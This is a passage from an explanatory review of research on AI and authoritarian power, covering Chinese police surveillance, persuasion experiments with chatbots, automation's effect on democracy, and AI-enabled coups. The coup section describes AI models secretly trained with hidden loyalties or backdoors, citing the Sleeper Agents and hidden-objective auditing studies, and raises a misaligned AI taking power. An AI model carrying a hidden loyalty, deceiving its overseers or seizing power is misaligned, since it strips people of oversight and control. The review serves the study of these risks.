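| Strategic advice | Generals, diplomats, intelligence analysts | General-purpose models that help with analysis | A "virtual Bismarck" that outplans any human rival |

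The evidence is best for surveillance, because police forces have been buying it for more than a decade and their contracts leave records.

### Whether police AI reduces unrest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition helps local governments in China prevent unrest, and whether those governments' purchases for this purpose make the firms that sell it more innovative. If both are true, repression and innovation strengthen each other.

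The study combined three kinds of records. News reports described 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. A finance ministry database listed nearly three million government contracts, including 28,023 between AI firms and the police or other public security agencies. A software register listed the products of 7,837 facial recognition firms. One police department in Heilongjiang province had ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

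Police in China bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area one level below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A fast-growing city might have more protests and more technology without one causing the other, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in the country, local conditions such as thunder helped predict whether a prefecture had unrest too. Unrest predicted this way raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

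Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the technology look like a cause of protest even if it suppresses unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how strongly the weather affected unrest in places with a lot of police AI and in places with little. A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of police AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest by about a quarter. The effect fell by half or more where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone did not suppress unrest.

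AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that places with police AI were calmer just because they were better run. But the main estimate is imprecise, and its margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The main analysis also omits contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of police AI contracts in Xinjiang, so it is weak evidence about the region where surveillance is heaviest. The analysis counts only reported unrest, but Beraja and colleagues doubt that censorship explains the result because they found similar patterns for more and less sensitive kinds of event.

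The finding about staff bears most directly on the cost of repression. A year after a local police force bought AI, it was hiring fewer people, and more of its recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This suggests that the software took over some patrol work, while the police still needed people to analyse its output.

The firms benefited as well. In the two years after its first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, roughly half of them for commercial customers. Its chance of starting to export tripled. Winning any government contract might explain part of this gain. Relative to firms that won contracts from other agencies in places with similar unrest, the gain was 4 to 10 products, depending on the method.

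There is fair evidence for both halves of the loop, but it comes from one technology in one country. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main reason for its success in AI.

### Who buys surveillance AI

Foreign governments with similar worries might want the same products. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021, mainly from company announcements and news reports. Among the 100 largest economies, China made 238 export deals with 83 countries, and the United States made 211 with 57.

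China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after adjusting for the buyer's wealth and distance and for any such difference in China's other high-technology exports. American sales had no such bias. Neither Chinese aid nor decisions by IBM, Microsoft and Google to restrict their own sales explained the pattern.

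Mature democracies imported the most surveillance AI, averaging about 18 deals each compared with between 8 and 9 for other countries, no doubt partly because they tend to be richer. Autocracies and weak democracies differ from them more in where and when they buy. In a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI. Their imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern. Mature democracies did not respond to unrest in this way.

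The effect of these imports is much less clear. Governments that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest tended to hold worse elections by the end of the period. Beraja and colleagues think that both probably resulted from a ruler's effort to tighten control, and do not claim that the AI damaged the elections. Imports of American surveillance AI were associated with a similar but less certain decline, so a government that could not buy from China might find another seller.

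Only one of the 21 countries that imported the most Chinese AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the other 23. But with so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big nearly one time in five.

### How well AI persuades

A ruler whose subjects support the regime has less need to watch or arrest them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on how far chatbots can change people's political opinions. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed an issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

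A typical model moved opinions by 9.4 points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, one of the models, participants kept 36% to 42% of the original change.

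Some ways of making a model more persuasive worked much better than others:

| Change to the model | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A second model that picks the most promising of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

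The last row is evidence against the fear that AI will persuade people mainly by exploiting personal information about each of them. It is weaker evidence against Amodei's version, in which an agent learns about someone over years, because these models had at most a few facts about each person and a few minutes with them.

The models were most persuasive when they made a great many claims. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But lying did not seem to help, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up.

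Later experiments tested newer models and compared AI with expert human persuaders. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on 6,157 people in November 2025 and found Grok 4 less persuasive than Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) pooled 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people and found that AI changed political attitudes more than the experts did. The experts included professional political canvassers, whom a party would have to pay if it didn't use AI.

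Changing someone's survey answers is easier than getting them to act, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to take real actions, such as signing a petition with their own name and email address. Conversations with AI had sizeable effects on both what people did and what they thought.

These numbers do not measure what a propaganda ministry could achieve. The participants had signed up for a study, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with a chatbot. A state could avoid this problem by putting its message into chatbots that people already use for work or homework. It could also block the opposing arguments that a British participant would meet the next day, which might make the effect last longer. But people who distrust their government may discount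 whatever its chatbot tells them. Experiments in a democracy cannot show whether the state's advantages would outweigh this distrust.

### Automated force and strategic advice

Autonomous weapons would replace the people whose refusal to obey orders matters most. Amodei imagines an "unbeatable army" of armed drones, each controlled by its own AI and all coordinated by a more powerful one. Early in 2026 he noted that the drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine were not yet fully autonomous. A drone for every citizen would need factories, batteries and repairs, which for now require workers.

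However, a human check can become worthless before anyone abolishes it if the people approving a killing have too little time to consider refusing. Israel's army used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The army says its analysts verified that each target met the requirements of international law. Investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues describe analysts who spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was male. The system's error rate was reportedly 10%, so 1,000 targets approved this way would include about 100 wrongly identified people.

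Strategic advice is the hardest of the four tools to assess, since outsiders rarely learn whether a plan succeeded because of an AI's advice. Claude's reported role in the Maven targeting system suggests that armed forces already use general-purpose models. Even a brilliant plan still needs someone to carry it out. The main danger is that an AI strategist, if loyal and truthful, would help a ruler use the other three tools well.

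### The same features under different regimes

Amodei thinks mass surveillance and mass propaganda aimed at a country's own people are illegitimate under any government, so some practices in democracies would be illegitimate too. The six-country comparison by Sania and colleagues is the most systematic attempt so far to find such practices.

They followed each of the six systems through ten stages of its life, from the original idea and its public justification to purchase, design, testing, launch, oversight and current state. Their sources included procurement notices, audits, leaked screenshots and journalists' investigations. At each stage they looked for features that made any of six characteristics of authoritarian rule easier to achieve:

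| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive capacity | The executive's control over force and threats | Israel linked Lavender to other military systems and defined targets loosely |
| Accountability erosion | Weaker or missing oversight | Russian law exempts security agencies from its limits on biometric data |
| Symbolic safeguards | Checks that reassure people but restrain nobody | American police must give a reason for searching Flock's number-plate records, but often enter a vague one |
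| Information control | Monopoly or manipulation of information, including invasive monitoring | China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) combines Uyghurs' medical, location and communications records |
| Anticipatory repression | Coercion before a person has done anything | Past protesters in Moscow, where the metro uses the Sfera face-scanning system, reported arrests before major holidays |
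| Boundary control | Categories that shut some groups out of their rights | In tests, Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck wrongly flagged more welfare applications from people who were not Dutch |

The features did not correspond neatly to regime type, and they did not depend on advanced AI. The cameras in Xinjiang use sophisticated recognition software, but investigators found that the authorities used simple rules to decide whom to detain. Moscow's authorities presented Sfera as a convenient way to pay for the metro, but by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests.

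The systems also differ in who controls them. IJOP and Sfera are highly centralised, so few officials are in a position to object. Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities and belong to businesses and homeowners' associations as well as police departments. With so many owners, it is hard to say who is responsible for misuse, and hard for any one authority to shut the network down.

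The regimes are still not equivalent. Sania and colleagues looked for features that help repression and left the study of features that limit it to later research. Of the six systems, SlimmeCheck is the only one that officials are known to have dismantled. Amsterdam shut it down after audits found bias, and the city had data showing that the software did worse than its existing process. The Chinese and Russian systems kept expanding, but so did the American and British ones, so one Dutch success is weak evidence of democracy's ability to correct itself.

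The sample is also small and unusual. Sania and colleagues needed systems with enough public documents in English, and they found the least about oversight of the Chinese, Russian and Israeli systems. Any apparent lack of safeguards in those systems could be partly due to missing documents.

### How the tools could fail a ruler

A ruler who replaces officials with AI agents has to trust the agents instead. OpenAI could not fully control its agents in 2026, and an autocrat's security service would have even more to fear from such failures, because its agents would have access to its weapons and files. Enemies could also use the system against the ruler, and an intruder could steal more from a state that collects more data about people. In 2021 the Cyber Partisans, a group of Belarusian hackers, broke into police and interior ministry databases and published information about officials and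 informers.

Citizens adapt too. In 2019 protesters in Hong Kong wore masks, hid behind umbrellas, paid cash for train tickets to avoid leaving a record, and pulled down lamp posts they suspected were being used to spy on them. The government banned masks, and a national security law in 2020, followed by many arrests, largely ended the protests. The protesters' tactics had made surveillance harder but could not stop a state that was willing to imprison people. The Chinese police study reports an average over several years, so it does not show whether facial recognition became less effective as people learned to avoid it.

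Dissidents can use some of the same technology. In 2020 a Belarusian developer living abroad demonstrated software that he said could identify masked riot police. Dissidents could also run a persuasive AI model without a large data centre. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model that had moved opinions by about 6 points and raised this to about 9 by adding a second model to choose its replies. It was then at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model from 2024.

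Amodei responds to such hopes by arguing that only comparably powerful AI can counter powerful AI, and that ordinary people will not have it. Open-weight models weaken his argument, because the best ones are only months behind the leading closed models. But running millions of copies takes data centres, which a government can seize or cut off from power. His argument is therefore more convincing for surveillance and force, where scale is decisive, than for propaganda, where a small model can compete.

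### From present systems to far more capable ones

The police study covers facial recognition up to 2020, before large language models were widely used. It is good evidence that an autocracy will buy AI to control unrest and that this can reduce the number of staff it needs. Its estimates of the size of the effect do not apply to systems that can read every message in a country, and there is no comparable record for those systems.

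The persuasion experiments come closer, because they include models of very different sizes. If the trend that Hackenburg and colleagues found continued, a hundred times as much computing power would add about 3.2 points, far short of brainwashing. But two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be about the same size, differed by 3.5 points because of how OpenAI trained them, so a better training method could achieve more than the trend suggests. There may still be limits to how far anyone can change a person's mind, whatever the technology.

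The greatest difficulty is that people's ability to restrain a ruler may not weaken gradually as machines replace them. If software lets a police force manage with half as many officers, the remaining officers can still refuse an order. Every system in these studies leaves people able to refuse, at least formally. If machines could also find, arrest and kill opponents, a ruler might need the cooperation of only a few technicians and commanders. A clearer sign that this is close would be a government that used weapons on its own citizens without a person approving each attack, or one that replaced its riot police with machines and kept control of the streets. More studies of cameras or chatbots would not show how close it is.

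## Rulers' need for workers and soldiers

A ruler with automated police would still need people to do the country's work, pay its taxes and fight its wars. Several theories hold that this need helped democracy spread. Small elites ruled most states for most of history, and in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries many of them let everyone else vote. If they did so because they needed ordinary people, or feared them, AI that replaced workers and soldiers could remove their reason for sharing power. This danger could arise even in a democracy that built transformative AI first and aligned it well.

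### Why an elite would give up power

Acemoglu and Robinson, the economists behind the "narrow corridor", built the best-known model of this. Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, describes a society with a rich elite that sets taxes and a poorer majority that cannot vote. The majority can revolt, but only at the rare times when people manage to organise. The elite then has three options:

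- **Repression** prevents the revolt but costs the elite part of its income.
- **Concessions** tax the rich and pay the rest, while the elite keeps power.
- **The vote** lets the majority set taxes from then on.

The elite loses less by making concessions than by giving people the vote, so it would choose concessions if people believed they would last. But the elite has no reason to continue them once the danger has passed.

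Suppose ordinary people earn 40 out of a national income of 100, and taxes could raise their income to 55 at most. They are able to revolt in one year out of five, and a revolt would destroy half the economy and give them the rest, or 50 a year. An elite that kept power would give them 55 in the years when they could revolt and 40 in the others, an average of 43, so they would do better to revolt. With the vote, they would get 55 every year and would have no reason to revolt.

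People could also threaten to punish a broken promise by revolting at the next opportunity. Acemoglu shows that this threat lets the elite credibly promise somewhat more, but not always enough. Acemoglu and Robinson also suggest that a small concession can look like weakness and encourage more radical demands, leaving the elite to choose between repression and full democracy.

Most moves to democracy in nineteenth-century Europe and twentieth-century Latin America came amid unrest. Earl Grey, the prime minister who widened the British franchise in 1832, reportedly said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But Acemoglu says only that some evidence is consistent with the theory that elites grant democracy to avoid revolution. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) argues instead that elections arise because they are a good way for members of an elite to share power, even if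 nobody threatens to rebel. Elites would still have that reason to hold elections after automation, unless automation also let one faction defeat all the others.

### What automation changes in the model

Suppose automation cuts ordinary people's earnings from 40 to 10, but a successful revolt would still leave them with 50 and a failed one with nothing.

| | Income without a revolt | Chance a revolt succeeds | Worth of a revolt | Does the elite face a threat? |
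|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 40 | 100% | 50 | Yes |
| After automation, with strong automated policing | 10 | 10% | 5 | No |
| After automation, with revolts as effective as before | 10 | 100% | 50 | Yes, a greater one |

With strong automated policing, a revolt has a 0.1 chance of success and is worth 0.1 × 50 = 5 to the people. That is less than the 10 they already have, so the elite can ignore them. If revolts still always succeeded, the people would gain 40 by revolting, compared with 10 before automation.

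The result therefore depends on both lost wages and the chance that a revolt succeeds. People who earn 40 need a chance above 80% to make a revolt worthwhile, while people who earn 10 need a chance above 20%. The possibility of failure is an addition to Acemoglu's model, in which every revolt succeeds. Without it, the model implies that poorer workers are more dangerous to the elite.

Losing jobs to machines could also make workers' strikes less likely to succeed. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* points out that a strike gets much of its power from the production it stops. If machines do nearly all the work, a general strike would stop very little production.

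Automation also gives the elite more reason to repress. Suppose the vote gives ordinary people 55 and the elite 40, with 5 lost because high taxes discourage production. Before automation, the elite have 60 without the vote, so granting it costs them 20. Afterwards they have 90, so it costs them 50, and they would pay much more for repression. Similarly, in Acemoglu's model, people in a very equal society have little reason to revolt, the elite in a very unequal one would rather repress them, and democracy emerges at intermediate levels of inequality. Even a strong threat of revolt in an automated economy might therefore lead to a police state.

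### Votes for soldiers

Foreign enemies gave elites another reason to share power. For much of the past two centuries, a country needed a very large army to win a major war. Von Knebel recounts in his review of democracy's causes that leaders found it easier to raise such armies if they extended political rights at the same time. A government's promise to reward soldiers later is hard to trust, like an elite's promise of concessions, because the government will need the soldiers less once the war is over. The vote made the promise more credible. Wars also required higher taxes, and the people who paid them wanted a say in government.

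Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around the time of major wars. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women over 30 in 1918. But European governments at that time also feared a revolution like Russia's, so the timing cannot show whether they were rewarding military service or trying to prevent unrest. A need for soldiers may help democracy, but it does not guarantee it. The Soviet Union later conscripted millions of people without giving them free elections.

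Automated armies would weaken this reason for sharing power. Von Knebel thinks drones will reduce governments' dependence on people, but does not expect them to replace all military personnel soon.

### How much the rich have to lose

Whether rich people accept democracy depends partly on how much they expect voters to take from them. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, identifies three economic conditions that affect this:

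- **Inequality.** The wider the gap, the more the majority gains by taxing the rich.
- **Average income.** In a richer country, the wealthy miss the money less.
- **Mobile wealth.** Owners who can move their assets abroad have less to fear from a hostile government. A landowner cannot take a field to another country.

All three changed in democracy's favour in the industrial countries during the twentieth century. Mass production needed skilled and semi-skilled workers, their wages rose, and businesses benefited from the schools and health care that voters wanted.

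Boix considers two kinds of automation. In the first, AI replaces everyone except highly skilled workers. In the second, it replaces all labour, so the owners of capital receive all the income from production. Both would make advanced economies richer and more unequal. He also expects AI to make wealth more mobile, because digital know-how can be used almost anywhere. This argument is more convincing for software than for data centres, which a government can tax or seize much as it can an oil field.

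He is more worried about poorer countries. If robots make cheap labour unnecessary, companies may move factories back to rich countries, and the countries they leave could lose the growth and middle class that support democracy. AI built in one democracy could therefore weaken democracies elsewhere.

Von Knebel's review brings these explanations together:

| Possible cause of democracy | Why elites shared power | What automation might do | Reason for doubt |
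|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and greater equality | Voters would take less from them | Increase both growth and inequality | Studies disagree about AI's effect on inequality |
| Fear of revolt | Reform cost less than fighting | Make repression cheaper | Rebels might also get autonomous weapons |
| Mass armies | Votes repaid military service | Reduce the need for soldiers | Armies will need some people for a long time |
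| Educated workers | Employers gained from public schooling | Reduce the need for skilled workers | AI development itself still depends on human talent |

He doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, partly because countries where more citizens own guns are not noticeably more democratic. That is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, which depends on people's ability to organise, whether or not they have guns. He also largely left out causes such as a history of political pluralism and democratic neighbours, because he considered them less central and harder to influence. If these causes matter more than he thinks, democracy depends less on the economy, and automation threatens it less.

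### Whether democracy is a passing phase

History gives a further reason for concern. In *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel notes that states have existed for about 5,000 years, and that nearly all were dictatorships until the past two centuries. Trends that have lasted two centuries often reverse. Several ancient Greek cities were close to democratic for about that long, and European witch-hunting spread and died out over a similar period.

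Garfinkel argues that full automation would end people's power to pressure rulers by striking or refusing conscription, and could make protests easy to suppress. It would also give elites more to fear from voters, many of whom might live on welfare payments. He sees the present as a brief period between industrialisation and automation in which conditions happen to suit democracy.

He estimated a roughly 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies in 1,000 years than today. The estimate assumes that at least a million people still exist and largely govern themselves, so it excludes futures in which AI systems rule. After reader comments, he lowered the figure to 65% and called it "mostly made-up".

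One reader questioned the choice of reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Democracy is very rare among all states but common among industrial states. If the set also includes the hunter-gatherer bands that preceded states, and if those bands made decisions together, autocracy is the exception, though researchers disagree about how equal early hunter-gatherers were. Garfinkel's critics also asked how often trends that have lasted two centuries go on to last much longer, as Christianity and Islam did, but nobody had counted.

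The record alone therefore supports little more than uncertainty, so much of the case for pessimism depends on the argument about automation. Garfinkel accepts that automation could have the opposite effect, because elites might be more willing to share if it made everyone much richer.

### The comparison with oil states

Some states already get most of their money without needing most of their citizens to work. According to the "resource curse" hypothesis, countries rich in natural resources tend to do worse on democracy, development and civil liberties. A government that lives on oil revenue can do without its citizens' taxes and use the money to keep the army and leading families loyal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a similar "intelligence curse" from AI, in which owners of capital produce wealth by renting AI workers instead of employing people.

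The Gulf monarchies are the closest comparison. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners with no political rights make up almost 90% of the population and do most of the work, as AI might elsewhere. Citizens receive generous benefits but cannot vote their rulers out. Von Knebel thinks autocracies of this kind could be the most stable, because they would keep some popular support. People could lose political power without becoming poor, at least while their rulers chose to keep paying them.

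Norway, the usual counterexample, was a stable democracy before it discovered large oil fields in 1969 and has remained one. In this respect, the countries now leading in AI, apart from China, are more like Norway than Saudi Arabia. But Norway still needed its workers, so it does not show what would happen to an established democracy that stopped needing them.

The comparison is also imperfect because Gulf governments own their oil, while private companies own most American AI. If those companies paid most of the taxes, the government would depend on them, and they might gain the influence taxpayers have now. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and argues that governments must pass it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

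### Losing influence under any regime

The theories discussed so far assume that at least some people remain in charge. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that nearly everyone could lose influence without a coup or any AI system rebelling.

People influence governments and markets deliberately, by voting, protesting and choosing what to buy, but also because governments and markets cannot work without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments also depend on officials, who use their own judgement when they apply a law.

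AI could replace people in each of these roles for sensible reasons. A company that kept human managers might lose to a competitor that used AI instead. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Citizens would then need AI to understand the law, and auditors would need it to check the AI that officials use. Elections would continue, but the winners would control less and less of what the government did.

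Competition between countries would make this hard to stop. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries limited AI to preserve their people's influence, the strongest economies might be those whose people had given up the most influence. An autocrat might also come to depend on systems whose advice no human could check. In this account, a democracy that automated its government to win the AI race could reduce its own voters' influence.

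Acemoglu's lectures later show how elections could survive but have little effect. Elites can offset the majority's votes by spending money on lobbying and other means of influence. In the simplest version of the model, they spend enough to get their way as often as they would without democracy. Smaller elites do better because each member has more to gain from the group's success. A few companies that owned most of the world's AI would be a small elite of this kind.

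Kulveit and colleagues describe how the process might work but don't estimate its probability. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has continued since 2025, so that assumption looks better now than it did then. *How to Count AIs* (2026) replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This does not answer the worry that votes will matter less, but it is a good reason to act early, while officials still carry out voters' decisions. For example, legislators could require judges and police commanders to be human. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests treating disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of regaining influence, since they often delegate decisions and later take them back.

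### Why democracy might last anyway

Institutions can outlive the conditions that produced them. US citizens kept the vote after the country ended conscription in 1973. Parties, courts and civic groups help protect a democracy, and politicians who grew up in one may not consider abolishing elections even if they could. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* cautions that these institutions also need power behind them. A court's ruling, for example, has force only if officials obey it.

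The period between the world wars suggests that neither institutions nor economic need can be relied on to protect democracy. *Why Democracies Survive* notes that nearly two-thirds of the world's democracies fell to dictators or occupying armies in about two decades. Rulers needed workers and soldiers as much as ever during that time. However, many of these democracies were new, so their collapse is weaker evidence about older ones.

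Wealth has been a better protection. Boix counts 69 democratic breakdowns from 1800 to 2007. Half occurred in countries with an income per person below $2,500 and a third in countries between $2,500 and $5,000. None occurred above $10,000. Hungary is a later exception, which V-Dem has classed as an electoral autocracy since 2018, when its income per person was well above $10,000. Von Knebel also cites research finding that economic development makes a democracy less likely to start declining but does not help once the decline has begun.

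*How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023) found that the share of countries that are democracies was still close to its all-time high, and that low incomes and young institutions explained the recent backsliding well. An earlier draft, *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), rated the risk of breakdown in the United States as extremely low. Diamond (2020) was more worried, reporting that the rate of democratic failure had risen from under 11% to 18% in 2009–2019. All three predate the sharp fall in America's V-Dem score in 2025.

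The theory cannot be tested directly with these records, because the rich democracies in them all needed their workers. Researchers cannot tell how much of the protection came from wealth and how much from that need. Boix considers a similar problem, that high income might stand in for equality, and replies that in highly developed countries inequality no longer seems to make democracy less stable.

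Boix also expects elections to correct some of the damage. Politicians who want to keep their jobs have a reason to use retraining, taxes or limits on the technology to help voters whom AI harms. This works only if the change is not too sudden and if money does not outweigh votes. The richest 0.01% of American households provided 10% to 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012.

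Governments could also spread ownership of AI. If automation creates a permanently unemployed class, Boix would give each person some capital at birth, perhaps paid for by a tax on robots. Recipients could spend only the returns, and only as adults. He prefers this to a basic income, which he thinks might discourage work and anger voters who have jobs. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution makes people depend on the state just as the state needs them less.

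In the worked example, if ordinary people owned enough capital to receive another 30, they would be back at 40. The vote would again cost the elite 20 instead of 50, so the elite would have less reason to abolish it. But a revolt would still succeed only one time in ten. Small shareholders usually cannot switch off the machines, whereas workers can refuse to work. Shared ownership would make an attack on democracy less tempting, but it would not restore people's ability to resist one unless the shares also carried real control.

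### What the labour data of 2026 can tell

AI has begun to affect some jobs, but governments and employers still need workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) described a report that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, with AI as a possible cause. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026).

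Even if AI caused the entire American shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, that is only about 1% of the country's jobs, far smaller than the fall from 40 to 10 in the worked example. These studies also count jobs, while the theory is about what rulers lose if people stop cooperating. Better measures would be the share of national income that goes to wages and the share of tax revenue that comes from workers. Personal income and payroll taxes still provide more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, and most of that is tax on wages. Employment figures also don't measure how many soldiers and police officers a government needs, which matters more than wages in the worked example.

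## Seizing power inside a democracy

A democracy that develops transformative AI first could still lose its freedom to its own leaders. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough legislators got past them to vote 190 to 0 against the decree, which lasted about six hours. The Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office. It credited the vote partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

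Machines might have carried out the same orders in full. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power illegally, even in an established democracy. The group might be a president and a few aides, generals, or the executives of an AI company.

### Three routes to a coup

A coup, like repression, normally needs many people who could refuse to take part. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson told Gultasli that soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, but that a developer could build AI workers to obey completely, and a leader could command enormous numbers of them.

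| Route | How it works | Human check it removes | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | AI systems that answer to the leader replace soldiers and officials | Subordinates who refuse, delay or resign | AI that obeys the law before any individual, bought from several developers |
| Hidden loyalties | Someone secretly trains an AI system to serve them, and others install it | Recruits who might expose the plot, and colleagues who might notice it | Independent inspection of models and their training |
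| Exclusive access | A few people control much stronger AI than anyone else has | Rivals, experts and officials able to understand the plan and oppose it | Access for several institutions, and disclosure of what the best systems can do |

A leader could openly take the first route, replacing people with AI, because each replacement might save money or help the country keep up with a rival. Suppose, for illustration, that a coup needs 50 people and each is 90% likely to cooperate. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them cooperate is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). If AI cuts the number to five, the chance rises to about 59%. Real people do not decide independently, because they watch what others do. Copies of one AI model are even less independent. An order that one copy obeys will probably work on the rest, so it helps to buy from several developers.

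Hidden loyalties in AI models would let a plotter avoid the riskiest part of a conspiracy, which is asking people to join. An executive, an engineer or a foreign spy could corrupt a model during training, and an army might then install it without knowing. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

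Inspectors with enough access can sometimes find such a secret. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed aim. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data discovered the aim, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The experiment was artificial, and a skilled plotter might hide a loyalty better, but the result suggests that an army should not accept a model after testing only its answers.

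Exclusive access could arise without anyone planning it. Davidson notes that the public can see new data centres being built but not a company improving its algorithms. If AI automated that work, a company might make ten years of progress in one and keep the resulting systems for its own research. A few hundred or a few thousand people might then control them. In Davidson's personal judgement, the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years is about 50%.

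Safety measures can also restrict access. Anthropic initially held back its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at hacking. This protected the public from criminals but left a powerful tool with fewer people. Anthropic briefed several government agencies and let some of them use the model, which reduces this problem only if the agencies are independent of one another.

All three routes need AI that can do much of the work of soldiers, officials or hackers, but armed forces in 2026 still depend on people. A plotter would also have to trust the AI, because asking many humans to check it would expose the plot. A misaligned AI might take power for itself.

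### Whether superintelligence would end democracy by default

A more pessimistic argument holds that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, even if it were aligned and a democracy had built it. Suppose the head of a government laboratory controls the first such system and decides to take over. The president sends the army, and the AI defeats it. Congress orders the laboratory to hand over the system, and the laboratory refuses. Elections might continue, but only as long as the person in control permitted them. The argument doesn't require that person to be a tyrant at the start, because the danger is that no one could stop them if they became one.

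The argument allows two exceptions. In one, AI improves slowly, many people control it at every stage, and no new generation can overpower all the copies of the previous one. A simple calculation shows how these conditions interact. Let a developer have a share *s* of the world's AI compute, and let its newest model get *g* times as much out of each unit of compute as everyone else's. If strength is compute multiplied by quality, the developer outmatches all the others together when

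*g* > (1 − *s*) / *s*

A developer with 10% of the compute would need a model more than nine times as effective as its rivals' to outmatch them combined, while one with 40% would need a model only 1.5 times as effective. Spreading compute widely therefore protects against larger jumps in ability, but a large enough jump would let one developer outmatch the rest however widely compute is spread.

In the other exception, the superintelligence itself protects democracy and refuses orders to violate people's rights. The developer would have to make it resist all attempts to remove this commitment, including the developer's own. If the commitment contained a mistake, people might then be unable to correct it. Someone also has to train the system, so the law would need to require a public, auditable training process before anyone was powerful enough to ignore the law.

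"By default" is too strong for the period just after such a system appears, because a laboratory needs electricity, chips and staff, and soldiers can surround its buildings or cut their power. The argument is much more convincing once AI runs weapons, factories and communications. Governments choose whether to give it those roles, so they have some time to set conditions.

### A state too strong or too weak

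Spreading AI widely also has a drawback, because criminals and private armies would get it too. The result could be a state too weak to govern, which Bullock and colleagues call an "absent Leviathan", rather than the despotic Leviathan they also describe.

They examine both dangers at three levels of government. AI could take over decisions that individual officials now make. Agencies could turn from collections of offices into single integrated systems, making it easier for whoever sets a system's rules to change every decision at once. Democratic feedback, the ways citizens tell the government what they want, would also change.

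Giving the government sole control of powerful AI would reduce the danger from private actors but increase the danger from the state, and giving it to everybody would do the reverse. Bullock and colleagues therefore want limits on how the state uses AI as well as on who has it. They recommend privacy-protecting technology, effective human oversight, rules that officials can adapt, and new ways for citizens to take part.

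### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

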